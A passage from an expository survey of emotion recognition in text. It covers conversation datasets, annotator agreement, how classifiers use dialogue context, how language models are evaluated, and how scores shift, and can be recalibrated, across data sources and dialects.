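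Earlier turns don't always reveal the emotion. The gold label for "Great, now he is waving back" is disgust because the speaker frowns and uses a flat tone, neither of which is in the transcript. In other cases the clue comes later. *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zahiri and Choi, 2017) includes a scene in which the character Joey suddenly says "Oh my god". Four people who could see the whole scene labelled the line joyful, sad, scared and scared. Two lines later Joey explains that he had felt as if he was falling, and all four labelled that line scared. A classifier can use later lines when it labels a finished transcript, but not when it has to react during a live chat.

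### The four standard datasets

Most research on emotion in dialogue uses the same four collections.

| Dataset | Source | Labelled lines | Labels besides neutral | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | *Friends* | About 13,700 | Anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise | 47% |
| EmoryNLP | *Friends*, first four seasons | 12,606 | Joyful, mad, peaceful, powerful, sad, scared | 30% |
| DailyDialog | Dialogues written for learners of English | About 103,000 | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise | 83% |
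| IEMOCAP | Ten actors in scripted and improvised scenes for two | About 7,400 | Anger, excitement, frustration, happiness, sadness | 23% |

None of these datasets records ordinary private conversation, so their neutral shares are a poor guide to how often people express emotion in a real chat. The dialogues in *DailyDialog* (2017) cover ten everyday topics, and *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022) reports that they average about eight turns. The neutral share also depends on which labels researchers keep. Many studies of IEMOCAP drop frustration and merge excitement with happiness, which raises the neutral share from 23% to 31%.

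Conversation datasets differ in what their annotators could see. An earlier team had labelled *Friends* dialogues from transcripts alone, with a kappa of 0.34. For MELD, Poria and colleagues had three graduate students label the lines again with the video, and kappa rose to 0.43. The transcript annotators had not agreed on an emotion for one character's "This guy fell asleep!", but the annotators who could see and hear him labelled it anger. The video probably helped, but the two projects also used different annotators and slightly different label lists, so it may not account for the whole increase. Testing a text classifier on MELD therefore means comparing it with labels that depend partly on faces and voices.

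For EmoryNLP, Zahiri and Choi had four crowd workers label the lines of each scene from a transcript. They started with 36 emotions and neutral, but agreement on the first quarter of the data was barely above chance (kappa 0.008). With seven labels, kappa rose to 0.14, and all four workers agreed on only 6% of lines. For about a quarter of the lines, no label had the most votes, so Zahiri and Choi took the gold label from one worker, whoever had been closest to the majority elsewhere.

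### How a classifier gets the earlier turns

The simplest method is to join several turns into one text. *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025) starts with the line to be labeled and adds lines on both sides until the text reaches RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens. Separators mark where the target line begins and ends. A short prompt, such as "Monica feels", then names the speaker and leaves a blank for the model to fill.

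The markers work only because the researchers trained the model with them. SamLowe's classifier learned from single comments, and if a user pastes in a whole conversation, the classifier returns one set of scores for all of it. A message at the end of a long conversation may also fall beyond the 512-token limit.

Other systems turn each line into a vector, and a second network then processes the vectors in order. DialogueRNN, the leading system when MELD came out, also tracks the speakers. It keeps a running summary of the conversation and a separate state for each person. When Joey speaks, the network updates his state using his new line, his previous state and a weighted summary of what everyone has said. A final network predicts the emotion from the updated state.

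These additions helped only a little on the text of MELD. Poria and colleagues report weighted F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. A model that received one line at a time scored 55.0 out of 100, one that also used the surrounding lines scored 56.4, and DialogueRNN scored 57.0. In 63% of DialogueRNN's correct predictions, the earlier line that the model weighted most heavily came from a different speaker, which Poria and colleagues took as a sign that speakers influence one another. This is weak evidence, because the test dialogues have 2.6 speakers on average, so most of the other lines come from someone else anyway.

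*Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (Jeong and Nyamathi, 2026) measured how much conversation history a model needs, varying the number of earlier turns from 0 to 200 and repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. On IEMOCAP with four labels, weighted F1 rose from 64.9 with no earlier turns to 79.4 with ten and 80.6 with thirty, after which it stopped improving. With six labels, the scores at the same three settings were 52.4, 62.8 and 64.8. On MELD, weighted F1 didn't rise. It was 59.2 with no earlier turns and 59.1 with ten.

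On IEMOCAP, context helped the model recognize sadness most, by 22 points, and anger least, by about 8. Angry lines often contain an accusation or a swear word, while a sad line may be just "I see" or "I guess". But on MELD, anger gained most, by 2.8 points in one version of the model, so the order probably depends on the dataset.

Jeong and Nyamathi attribute the difference between the datasets to length. A MELD dialogue has about ten lines and an IEMOCAP dialogue about ninety, so MELD provides less history to use. But I would expect even three or four earlier lines to help with a reply like "Fine.", and they didn't raise the average.

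Continuity is another likely reason. An actor in IEMOCAP may stay sad for most of a scene, so the earlier turns reveal the emotion even if they don't clarify the words. In MELD, a character's emotion usually changes by the next line. *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* (Peuvot, Besançon et al., 2026) also attributes the gains from context in speech to emotional and conversational continuity rather than speaker identity. A model that mostly repeats a speaker's earlier emotion will do well in steady conversations but badly when the emotion changes. On MELD, DialogueRNN detected 66% of the changes in a speaker's emotion but identified the new emotion correctly in only 37%.

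### Errors that remain with full context

Large language models can read a whole conversation and label a line when asked, without training on labelled examples. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* tested four of them on three of the datasets, giving each model all the earlier turns and the speakers' names. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 among the four models. EmoryNLP's labels joyful, mad and scared are listed under joy, anger and fear.

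| Emotion | MELD | DailyDialog | EmoryNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70–0.72 | 0.69–0.83 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Joy | 0–0.60 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Anger | 0.43–0.56 | 0.36–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Surprise | 0.37–0.58 | 0.23–0.38 | Not in list |
| Sadness | 0.40–0.47 | 0.15–0.27 | 0.33–0.39 |
| Fear | 0.25–0.33 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Disgust | 0.24–0.40 | 0.20–0.28 | Not in list |
| Powerful | Not in list | Not in list | 0.05–0.11 |
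| Peaceful | Not in list | Not in list | 0.03–0.11 |

Qwen-32B's score of zero for joy on MELD is probably a scoring fault, since it scored 0.52 and 0.56 for joy on the other two datasets. It may have answered with a word such as "happiness" that was not on the list of labels. Several of the published macro F1 scores are too low because the sum of the per-label scores was divided by eight or ten, although there are only seven labels. Dividing by seven gives 0.42 to 0.52 on MELD, 0.32 to 0.41 on DailyDialog and 0.27 to 0.35 on EmoryNLP.

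If 83% of DailyDialog's test lines are neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.76. The models score 0.63 to 0.77, which makes DailyDialog look like the easiest dataset. The program's macro F1 would be only 0.13, so the models do recognise other emotions, but weighted F1 doesn't show this.

The researchers read 300 of the models' errors and noticed that many involved negations, exclamations, interjections such as "ugh", or short replies. They then automatically searched the full test sets for these features. On DailyDialog, the models mislabelled about 45% to 50% of the lines with a negation or an exclamation mark. Interjections and questions came next, and short replies caused fewer errors.

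These rates don't show that the punctuation or the "not" confused the models. Lines with an exclamation mark are probably emotional more often than other lines, and the models make more errors on emotional lines. If most short replies are neutral, that may be why they look easy. It would be fairer to compare error rates with and without each feature among lines that have the same gold label.

Four people relabelled 200 lines from each of the four datasets to find out how many errors came from doubtful gold labels. The researchers treated the original label as a fifth opinion and averaged Cohen's kappa over all pairs. It was 0.43 for MELD, where the annotators also had the video and sound, 0.14 for EmoryNLP, 0.29 for DailyDialog and 0.27 for IEMOCAP. The MELD and EmoryNLP figures match those the datasets' creators had published to two decimal places. Such a close match would be unlikely with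 new annotators and a small sample, so these figures may not be independent confirmation.

At least four of the five labels matched on only 35% of the lines, and most of those lines were neutral. Fear, disgust and sadness appeared mostly on lines where three or fewer labels matched. The researchers chose the sample to include every emotion. If that made rare emotions more common than in the full datasets, at least four labels would match on more than 35% of the lines in those datasets.

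They also looked for causes of disagreement by marking 100 lines per dataset for features such as unclear intent, missing context and the absence of emotional words. A simple model used these features to predict whether agreement would be low, medium or high, with an accuracy between 0.58 on EmoryNLP and 0.84 on MELD. They tested it on only about 25 lines per dataset and reported no comparison with always guessing the most common level.

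### Is it enough for a label to be plausible?

If people disagree this much, a model that differs from the gold label may still have given a reasonable answer. The researchers therefore rescored eight language models, counting a label as correct if any of the five annotators had chosen it. Accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.97.

This standard is very easy to meet. If five annotators each had an independent 30% chance of choosing neutral, at least one would choose it on 83% of lines (1 − 0.7⁵). Real annotators tend to agree with one another, which lowers the figure. The table roughly estimates how a program that always answered "neutral" would do, assuming that annotators choose neutral as often as it occurs in the full dataset and agree on it as closely as the kappas above imply.

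| Dataset | Always "neutral" (estimate) | Eight language models |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 0.77 | 0.79–0.93 |
| DailyDialog | 0.98 | 0.81–0.97 |
| EmoryNLP | 0.74 | 0.74–0.93 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.55 | 0.70–0.88 |

The estimates would be lower if the 200 lines included a smaller share of neutral lines than the full datasets. Even so, an accuracy of 0.9 on DailyDialog is weak evidence that a model can recognise emotions. When the language models agreed with one another, 76% to 86% of their answers were neutral or positive.

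The researchers also propose an automatic version with a language model as the judge. The model receives a line, the conversation and one emotion at a time, and decides whether that emotion is plausible. They tested six judges against the five annotators, again counting an emotion as plausible if any annotator had chosen it. Kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, so the judges were clearly better than chance but far from interchangeable with the annotators.

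The false positive rates reported in the paper are overall error rates, since each of the 24 is exactly 1 minus the accuracy. The paper calls the judges conservative because these rates are low, but they don't show how often a judge accepts an emotion that no annotator chose, which a user would need to know to tell whether the judge is too permissive.

A plausibility test can find labels that nobody would defend, but it can't detect a classifier's consistent preference for one plausible label over another. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies could pass as either neutral or angry, and people split evenly between the two. A classifier that labeled all 200 neutral would make no errors on them by this standard, yet it would find no anger where people would report about 100 cases. Scoring each label by its share of the annotators' votes would at least separate a popular reading from one that a single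 annotator chose.

### A test on disputes

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) compared a classifier trained on tweets with a prompted model on 2,025 arguments between online participants playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received something else, while the seller insisted the listing had never promised one. Both had posted bad reviews. The disputes averaged 10.7 turns, and 19% ended without a settlement.

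The classifier was a version of T5, a Google language model, that assigned each turn one of six emotions without using the other turns. It had no neutral label, so it labelled "Huh?" and "What if the shirt has been damaged?" as joy. The prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, divided a total weight of 1 among several emotions. Its full version added neutral and compassion as options and included a few labelled examples and the earlier turns.

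After the dispute, participants rated how much frustration each side had expressed. Rakshit and colleagues averaged the emotion labels over each dispute and compared them with these ratings. For anger, the correlation with the ratings was 0.29 using T5's labels and 0.54 using GPT-4o's. For fear, it was 0.03 and 0.36. The two models had similar correlations for joy, at −0.33 and −0.36.

They then used the averages to predict how satisfied participants were with the result, the process, the relationship and themselves. For a subset of 406 disputes, the table shows R², the share of variation in satisfaction that the emotion labels account for.

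| Labels from | Mean R² |
|---|---|
| T5, each turn alone | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o with labelled examples | 0.250 |
| The same, with compassion and neutral added | 0.258 |
| The same, with the earlier turns added | 0.267 |

Dialogue history accounted for 0.009 of the total improvement over T5, or about 6%. Nearly all of the rest came with the switch to GPT-4o, which also introduced labelled examples and, apparently, graded weights instead of a single label. The lack of a neutral option explains little of T5's poor result, because GPT-4o did much better even without one.

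The experiment is a weak test of context, however, because an average over a whole dispute can stay the same when the labels of individual turns change, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers did collect human labels for 100 individual turns, which GPT-4o and three other language models matched better than T5 did, but they don't report how much of that advantage came from the conversation history. Accuracy on single turns also matters because they used GPT-4o's labels to track anger through the disputes. They found that sellers answered anger with anger in disputes that failed and stayed calmer in those that ended in a settlement.

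### How a long reply becomes one score

Messages between people are often too short to interpret, but a chatbot's reply may exceed the classifier's limit of 512 tokens, very roughly 380 English words.

Splitting the reply into sentences avoids the limit. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, did this for debates in which pairs of language models discussed controversial topics for 20 turns. SamLowe's classifier scored each sentence separately, and they combined the scores into an average weighted by length:

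p(e) = Σₛ (lₛ / L) · pₛ(e)

Here pₛ(e) is the score of emotion e for sentence s, lₛ is the number of characters in that sentence, and L is the total over all sentences. Suppose a reply begins with a polite summary, continues with "You are lying to me." and ends with an offer to go on talking. With made-up but realistic anger scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Sentence | Characters | Anger score | Contribution to the average |
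|---|---|---|---|
| Polite summary | 140 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| "You are lying to me." | 20 | 0.85 | 0.057 |
| Offer to go on talking | 140 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Whole reply | 300 | | 0.071 |

The reply scores 0.071 for anger, below both the usual threshold of 0.5 and the 0.15 that worked best for anger on GoEmotions. Most readers would remember the accusation, but it makes up only a fifteenth of the text. An unweighted average of the sentence scores would be 0.29, and the highest sentence score is 0.85.

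Averaging can still reveal an emotion that runs through a whole reply. In the debates that Ko and Geiping studied, GPT-4o mini's average gratitude score rose from 0.013 in the first turns to 0.183 in the last ones, as the models started thanking and praising each other. Anger averaged between 0.001 and 0.004 for every model. With an average of 0.004, at most 0.5% of the text could have scored 0.8 or more, so the classifier found very little anger, but a few replies could still have contained a short, sharp remark. A separate language model rated the negativity of Grok 4.1's messages at 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't contradict the low anger scores because a message can be negative without being angry. The paper reports no human check of the emotion scores, so it is unclear whether the classifier missed anything.

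Taking the highest sentence score would catch the accusation, but it would also make long replies look angrier. At a threshold of 0.15, SamLowe's model had a false positive rate of 2.7% on GoEmotions. At that rate, a calm reply of one sentence would have a 2.7% chance of being falsely flagged, and a calm reply of 20 sentences would have a 42% chance, if errors on different sentences are independent. In a study comparing a model that writes long replies with one that writes short replies, the difference in length could look like a difference in anger.

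Both methods also score each sentence separately from the sentences around it. If a reply reads "The update deleted my files. Oh, great.", the classifier receives "Oh, great." on its own, just as it would in the flatmates' chat.

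## What happens to the labels when the text comes from a different source?

Domain shift is a difference between the text a classifier learned from and the text a researcher applies it to. It is easy to overlook because a classifier returns scores between 0 and 1 for any text. SamLowe's model learned from short Reddit comments, but it also scores film dialogue, software documentation and AI-written text.

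### What can change between two sources

Two other datasets are useful to compare with GoEmotions. For *XED*, Öhman, Pàmies and colleagues (2020) had students label film subtitles with Plutchik's eight emotions or neutral. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected labelled texts in 28 languages. The English texts are social media posts, including some personal stories from Reddit.

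The most obvious change is in vocabulary and style. Bostan and Klinger (2018), in *An Analysis of Annotated Corpora for Emotion Classification in Text*, point out that journalists try to sound objective, that tweets have to be brief, and that fairy tales probably convey emotion more indirectly than blogs do. A classifier that has learned to recognise anger from swearing will find little swearing in headlines.

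How often an emotion is labelled also varies by source. Surprise is the gold label for 2.6% of the test comments in GoEmotions, about 10% of the subtitles in XED and 28.9% of the English test texts in BRIGHTER. A classifier learns these shares during training. When a text's words give little evidence for or against surprise, the score that minimises the training loss is the share of similar training texts labelled surprise, which is much lower in GoEmotions than in BRIGHTER.

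Datasets may also use different thresholds for assigning a label. In GoEmotions, two raters' votes were enough for a gold label. For BRIGHTER, between 5 and 30 people rated each emotion in an English text from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Muhammad and colleagues counted an emotion as present if at least two people rated it above 0 and the average rating exceeded 0.5. Suppose ten people rate a post for fear. If two choose 3 and the rest choose 0, the average is 0.6 and the post is labeled as fear, although eight people saw none. If four choose 1 and the rest choose 0, the average is 0.4 and the post doesn't get the label. Two datasets can therefore label the same mildly worried post differently even if all the annotators understand fear the same way.

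Finally, the same label can mean different things in different datasets. A GoEmotions rater could label a worried comment nervousness, while an XED annotator had only fear. XED's annotators also took the speaker's point of view, whereas BRIGHTER defines its labels as what most people would think the speaker felt. Sometimes the boundary between labels is unclear even within a single dataset. Koufakou, Nieves and Peller (2024), in *Towards a new Benchmark for Emotion Detection in NLP*, found two comments on the programming site GitHub that wished someone good luck, one labeled love and the other joy.

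### Early comparisons between datasets

Bostan and Klinger ran the first systematic test of how well emotion classifiers transfer to other datasets. They trained a simple classifier based on word counts on each of 12 datasets and tested it on the other 11. Classifiers nearly always did best on the dataset they were trained on. One exception was DailyDialog, on which a classifier trained on blog posts did better than one trained on DailyDialog itself.

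They also measured how similar the datasets' vocabularies were, using the 5,000 most common words in each. This similarity correlated at only 0.32 with how well a classifier transferred, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The measure was crude, but these classifiers used only words, so vocabulary should matter more for them than for RoBERTa. Other differences between the datasets must have mattered a good deal.

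Combining datasets for training has had mixed results. Bostan and Klinger found no dataset for which training on all the others together was the best choice. Koufakou and colleagues trained DistilRoBERTa, the smaller version of RoBERTa that Hartmann used, on the combined training sets of 11 newer datasets. Macro F1 rose by 9 to 19 points on six of the datasets and changed by no more than a point on the other five.

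The six datasets that gained were all fairly small, with about 1,000 to 7,300 texts each. The researchers trained the model for only two passes over the data, which is very little for a dataset of 1,000 texts. When trained only on programmers' posts from the site Stack Overflow, the model found no fear or surprise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training, which would not require labels from other sources.

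Demszky and colleagues had already shown that training on one source can help with another if some labels from the new source are available. They took a model trained on GoEmotions and trained it further on each of nine other emotion datasets. It did better on all nine than a model without the GoEmotions training, especially when there were few examples from the new dataset. But most people who download a classifier use its scores without training it further.

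### Three sets of labels on the same texts

In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Emily Öhman and Anna Koufakou tested how reliable those scores are, using GoEmotions, XED and the English part of BRIGHTER. They studied anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, the five emotions that all three datasets include.

In their first experiment, Öhman and Koufakou trained a single RoBERTa encoder on all three datasets, with a separate classification layer, or head, for each dataset's labels. All three heads use the same vector for each text, so their scores can differ only because they learned from different labelled texts. Five emotions and six ordered pairs of datasets give 30 comparisons. The order matters because the texts come from the second dataset in each pair. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

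The most striking result was for fear. On the 2,765 test texts from BRIGHTER, the BRIGHTER fear head flagged 70.8% as fearful and the GoEmotions fear head flagged 7.6%. But both heads ranked the texts from least to most fearful in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.897 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Switching heads would therefore greatly change a researcher's estimate of the share of fearful texts, but would produce a similar list of the hundred most fearful.

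Some BRIGHTER texts express fear by either standard. The GoEmotions head flagged fear in BRIGHTER texts about five times as often as raters did in the GoEmotions test comments, where only 1.4% have fear as a gold label. The longer label list in GoEmotions is not the main reason for the gap between the heads. When Öhman and Koufakou combined the GoEmotions scores for fear and nervousness, the average difference from the BRIGHTER scores fell only from 0.517 to 0.507.

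Across all 30 comparisons, the rank correlation averaged 0.756, and only three were below 0.5. These figures probably overstate how similarly two classifiers trained on separate datasets would rank the same texts, because the shared encoder learned from all three datasets. Unlike a classifier trained only on GoEmotions, the GoEmotions head here uses vectors that BRIGHTER's labels helped to shape.

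### Differences of scale and differences of ranking

The logit of a score p is its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose two classifiers give a text logits z₁ and z₂ for the same emotion. Öhman and Koufakou distinguish four ways these logits can be related across a collection of texts.

| Relationship | Formula | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | z₂ = z₁ + b | One classifier gives higher scores throughout |
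| Shift and stretch | z₂ = a·z₁ + b, with a > 0 | One classifier's scores are also more extreme |
| Any increasing function | z₂ = g(z₁), with g increasing | The scales differ in a more complicated way |
| Different ranking | No increasing function fits | The classifiers put the texts in different orders |

A formula can convert one classifier's scores into the other's under any of the first three relationships, but not when the rankings differ.

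A made-up example with four texts shows why. The second column gives the scores of a classifier trained on the target source. Classifiers A and B were trained on other sources, and both give scores that are too low. The shifted columns give their scores after adding 2 to every logit.

| Text | Target classifier | A | A shifted | B | B shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
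| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The shift makes A match the target classifier exactly. It also gives B the right average, and at a threshold of 0.6 B now flags half of the texts, as the target classifier does. But B flags texts 1 and 3, while the target classifier flags 3 and 4. Neither another shift nor a more flexible increasing function would fix this, because B scores text 1 above text 4 and any increasing function keeps that order. B therefore cannot flag text 4 without also flagging text 1.

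A difference in prevalence is one possible source of a constant shift. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text expresses surprise are the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in its words. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the evidence means the same in both sources and only the prevalence changes, from π₁ to π₂, every logit moves by the same amount:

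b = ln(π₂ / (1 − π₂)) − ln(π₁ / (1 − π₁))

The base rate of surprise rises from 2.6% in GoEmotions to 28.9% in BRIGHTER, a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds. With that shift, a GoEmotions score of 0.10 would become 0.63.

Öhman and Koufakou tested how much such formulas reduce the disagreement between heads. Without correction, two heads' scores for the same emotion differed by 0.193 on average. A shift calculated from the training sets' prevalences alone cut this to 0.096 and helped in 26 of the 30 comparisons. The best constant shift reduced the difference to 0.076, and the best increasing function only to 0.069. For the typical pair of heads, the remaining difference was about 1.1 times the difference between two training runs of the same head. So most of the disagreement between heads is a constant shift, and prevalence accounts for a large part of it.

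A small difference after correction doesn't always mean that two heads agree closely. On GoEmotions comments, the fear scores of the BRIGHTER and GoEmotions heads differed by 0.377 before correction and by only 0.012 afterwards, but their rank correlation was a moderate 0.609. Few of these comments express fear, so nearly all the GoEmotions head's scores must be close to zero. A correction that pushes the BRIGHTER head's scores towards zero will therefore bring the two sets of scores close together, even if it ranks the comments partly in the wrong order.

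### What separate models lose

The second experiment is closer to what users do. Öhman and Koufakou trained three RoBERTa models, one per dataset, and tested each on the other two datasets. They compared the results with those of the native model, which was trained on the target dataset. The table shows F1, averaged over the five emotions, for models trained on another dataset and tested on BRIGHTER or GoEmotions. The thresholds come from either the model's original dataset or labelled texts in the target dataset.

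| Trained on | Tested on | F1, original threshold | F1, target threshold | F1 of native model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | BRIGHTER | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| XED | BRIGHTER | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| XED | GoEmotions | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

With its original thresholds, the XED model looks useless on BRIGHTER, but lowering them raises its F1 to four fifths of the BRIGHTER model's. On GoEmotions, new thresholds help the BRIGHTER model somewhat and the XED model not at all. The BRIGHTER model's AUROC of 0.855 on GoEmotions would look respectable in isolation, but emotions are much rarer in that dataset, so a model has to rank texts very well to keep false flags from far outnumbering correct ones.

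Öhman and Koufakou split the Brier score into parts to separate problems of scale from problems of ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the gold label (1 or 0), so lower is better. Miscalibration is the part of this error that applying the best increasing function to the scores could remove. Discrimination is how much the corrected scores reduce the error compared with giving every text the same score, equal to the emotion's prevalence.

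Transferred models had a Brier score 0.112 higher than native models on average. Miscalibration accounted for 0.088 of this and lost discrimination for the other 0.024. Even the native models' discrimination lowered the Brier score only slightly, because there is little room for improvement when most texts lack a given emotion. Transferred models lost 55.3% of that discrimination overall, and at least half in 22 of the 30 cases.

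This loss looks smaller when the same models are compared by AUROC. On GoEmotions, the native model's AUROC was 0.950 and the BRIGHTER model's was 0.855. Since guessing gives 0.5, the BRIGHTER model lost about a fifth of the native model's advantage over chance. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts, while discrimination in the Brier score also depends on how cleanly the scores separate the texts with an emotion from the rest.

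Agreement between the heads in the first experiment was a poor predictor of success in the second. In 23 of the 30 cases, the two heads' rank correlation was at least 0.7, yet in 15 of those 23 the transferred model lost half or more of the native discrimination. This may be partly because the heads shared an encoder and the separate models did not. A researcher who finds that two classifiers rank texts alike still doesn't know whether people would rank the texts that way.

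### How much recalibration repairs

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's scores without retraining it. Öhman and Koufakou compared six methods and, to keep the comparison fair, also applied each one to the native model.

| Correction | What it requires from the target source | Extra Brier score compared with native model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.112 |
| Shift calculated from prevalence | Prevalence of each emotion | 0.055 |
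| Shift estimated from the scores | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
| The same, after calibrating the model on its original source | Unlabelled texts | 0.125 |
| Fitted shift | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Fitted shift and stretch (Platt scaling) | Labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Fitted increasing function (isotonic regression) | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

The simplest correction based on labels, adding a single number to each logit, removed about 72% of the extra error. More flexible methods removed little more. Calculating the shift from prevalence removed about half, but this requires already knowing the prevalence, which many studies are trying to measure.

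The method in the table that needs no labels is much more convenient, but it made the scores slightly worse. It takes the average score as a first estimate of the prevalence, shifts the scores to match, and repeats this with the new average until the estimate stops changing. It assumes that texts with an emotion look the same in both sources and differ only in how common they are, which evidently isn't true of these datasets.

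The number of labels needed depends on the target dataset. About 50 randomly chosen texts were nearly enough for XED. GoEmotions needed more because most of its emotions are rare. If 1.4% of comments express fear, about half of all random samples of 50 contain no fearful comment, which leaves nothing to fit. Extra labels hardly helped for BRIGHTER, because a bigger sample can't correct the ranking.

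The XED model has both kinds of problem on BRIGHTER. The table gives its extra Brier score for three emotions, its F1 gap from the native model with new thresholds, and the rank correlation between the XED and BRIGHTER heads in the first experiment.

| Emotion | Rank correlation | No correction | Fitted shift | Increasing function | F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.80 | 0.404 | 0.094 | 0.039 | 0.03 |
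| Joy | 0.45 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| Surprise | 0.33 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.21 |

Fear has by far the largest error before the threshold is corrected and the smallest afterward. With the right threshold, the XED model can find fearful posts almost as well as the native model, although the uncorrected scores alone would suggest that fear transfers worst.

### Two meanings of surprise

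Surprise is the only emotion whose label seems to mean different things in different datasets. Transferred models lost 81.7% of the native discrimination for it. The label isn't especially hard to learn in BRIGHTER, where the native model has an AUROC of 0.884, but the GoEmotions and XED models reach only 0.641 and 0.659 there.

The XED and BRIGHTER heads may differ on surprise because XED's annotators labelled lines that sound surprised, while BRIGHTER's labelled events that would surprise someone. The XED head ranks "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won." higher for surprise than about 77% of BRIGHTER texts, but the BRIGHTER head ranks it higher than only 5%. For "After we moved, they stopped immediately.", the figures are 16% with the XED head and 89% with the BRIGHTER head. That sentence describes a sudden change but contains no exclamation or word of astonishment. Two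 examples are too few to confirm this explanation.

The two heads disagree partly because the BRIGHTER head learned a pattern in its annotators' labels that the XED head did not learn. Öhman and Koufakou found 103 texts that the BRIGHTER head placed in its top quarter for surprise and the XED head placed in its bottom quarter. BRIGHTER's annotators had labelled 64% of these texts with surprise, but only one of the 28 texts that the heads ranked the opposite way.

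These differences can change a study's conclusions. For each pair of datasets and each of the five emotions, Öhman and Koufakou asked which dataset contained more of the emotion. In 8 of the 15 comparisons, the answer depended on which head scored the text. When they replaced each head's scores with percentile ranks, which removes differences of scale, five of these disagreements disappeared and three remained.

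They then tested the heads on two collections of tweets that none of them had been trained on, 6,837 from 2016 and 4,144 from 2017. For each head, they ranked all the tweets together by surprise and compared the average percentile of each collection. The 2016 tweets ranked 2.4 percentile points higher than the 2017 tweets with the BRIGHTER head (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6), but 1.5 points lower with the XED head (0.4 to 2.6). There was no clear difference with the GoEmotions head.

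Both differences are small, and the intervals don't account for the number of comparisons or for variation between training runs, although the signs were the same in all three runs. The reversal also appears only with percentile ranks, while the average scores differed in the same direction under all three heads. The share of these tweets that people labelled with surprise differed by 0.3 percentage points between the collections, which is within sampling error. Each head can therefore produce a statistically significant trend that the human labels don't support.

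The experiments cover only five emotions, English text and one type of encoder. The 30 comparisons are far from independent because they come from just three datasets. The heads learned from different texts as well as different labels, so the results can't show how much of a disagreement comes from the annotators' instructions and how much from the writing they labelled. Separating the two would require the same texts labelled under each set of instructions.

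### When only the summary changes

A conclusion can also change when the texts and the scores stay the same. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), a post on the researcher website Research Communities by Springer Nature, Ryan SangBaek Kim describes a study of whether more complex stories are more emotionally intense. The study used 351,734 English-language stories about relationships from public online forums between 2012 and 2023 (Kim, *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives*, 2026). The measure of complexity included a story's length and the variety of its vocabulary. The emotional scores came from VADER, which uses fixed rules and a word list to rate how positive or negative a text is. Kim describes the resulting dataset in *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)* (2026).

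Suppose a story has n sentences with valence scores v₁ to vₙ, where positive numbers are pleasant and negative ones unpleasant. Kim compared three ways of summarising them:

| Summary | Formula | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the net valence | \|Σvᵢ / n\| | −0.061 |
| Mean absolute valence | Σ\|vᵢ\| / n | 0.186 |
| Root mean square | √(Σvᵢ² / n) | 0.220 |

If a story has one sentence that scores 0.8 and another that scores −0.8, its net valence is 0, the same as a story with no emotion. The other two summaries both give 0.8. Complex stories look very slightly less intense than simple ones when measured by net valence, and somewhat more intense when measured by the other two.

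Length probably contributes to the difference. A long story has more sentences whose scores can cancel out, so its net valence will tend to be closer to zero even if its sentences are just as emotional as a short story's. Because the complexity measure includes length, this alone could lower the first correlation. All three correlations are weak, with the strongest accounting for less than 5% of the variation, and Kim's post stresses that the stories come from one kind of online setting. The study didn't use a trained emotion classifier, but researchers who average a classifier's scores over sentences face the same choice.

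### Errors that differ between groups of writers

Domain shift can occur within a single source if some of its writers use a dialect that was rare in the training data. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studies African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. A speaker might say "I be out every Friday" to mean that they are regularly out on Fridays. AAVE also has its own conventions for expressing emotion. "You're a fool" is often friendly teasing among African Americans, but outsiders may take it as an insult.

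The researchers used 875 tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. They chose about half of the sample from tweets that a program had found to contain many AAVE features. Only African American annotators who spoke AAVE supplied the gold labels for that half. Annotators from both groups labelled the rest.

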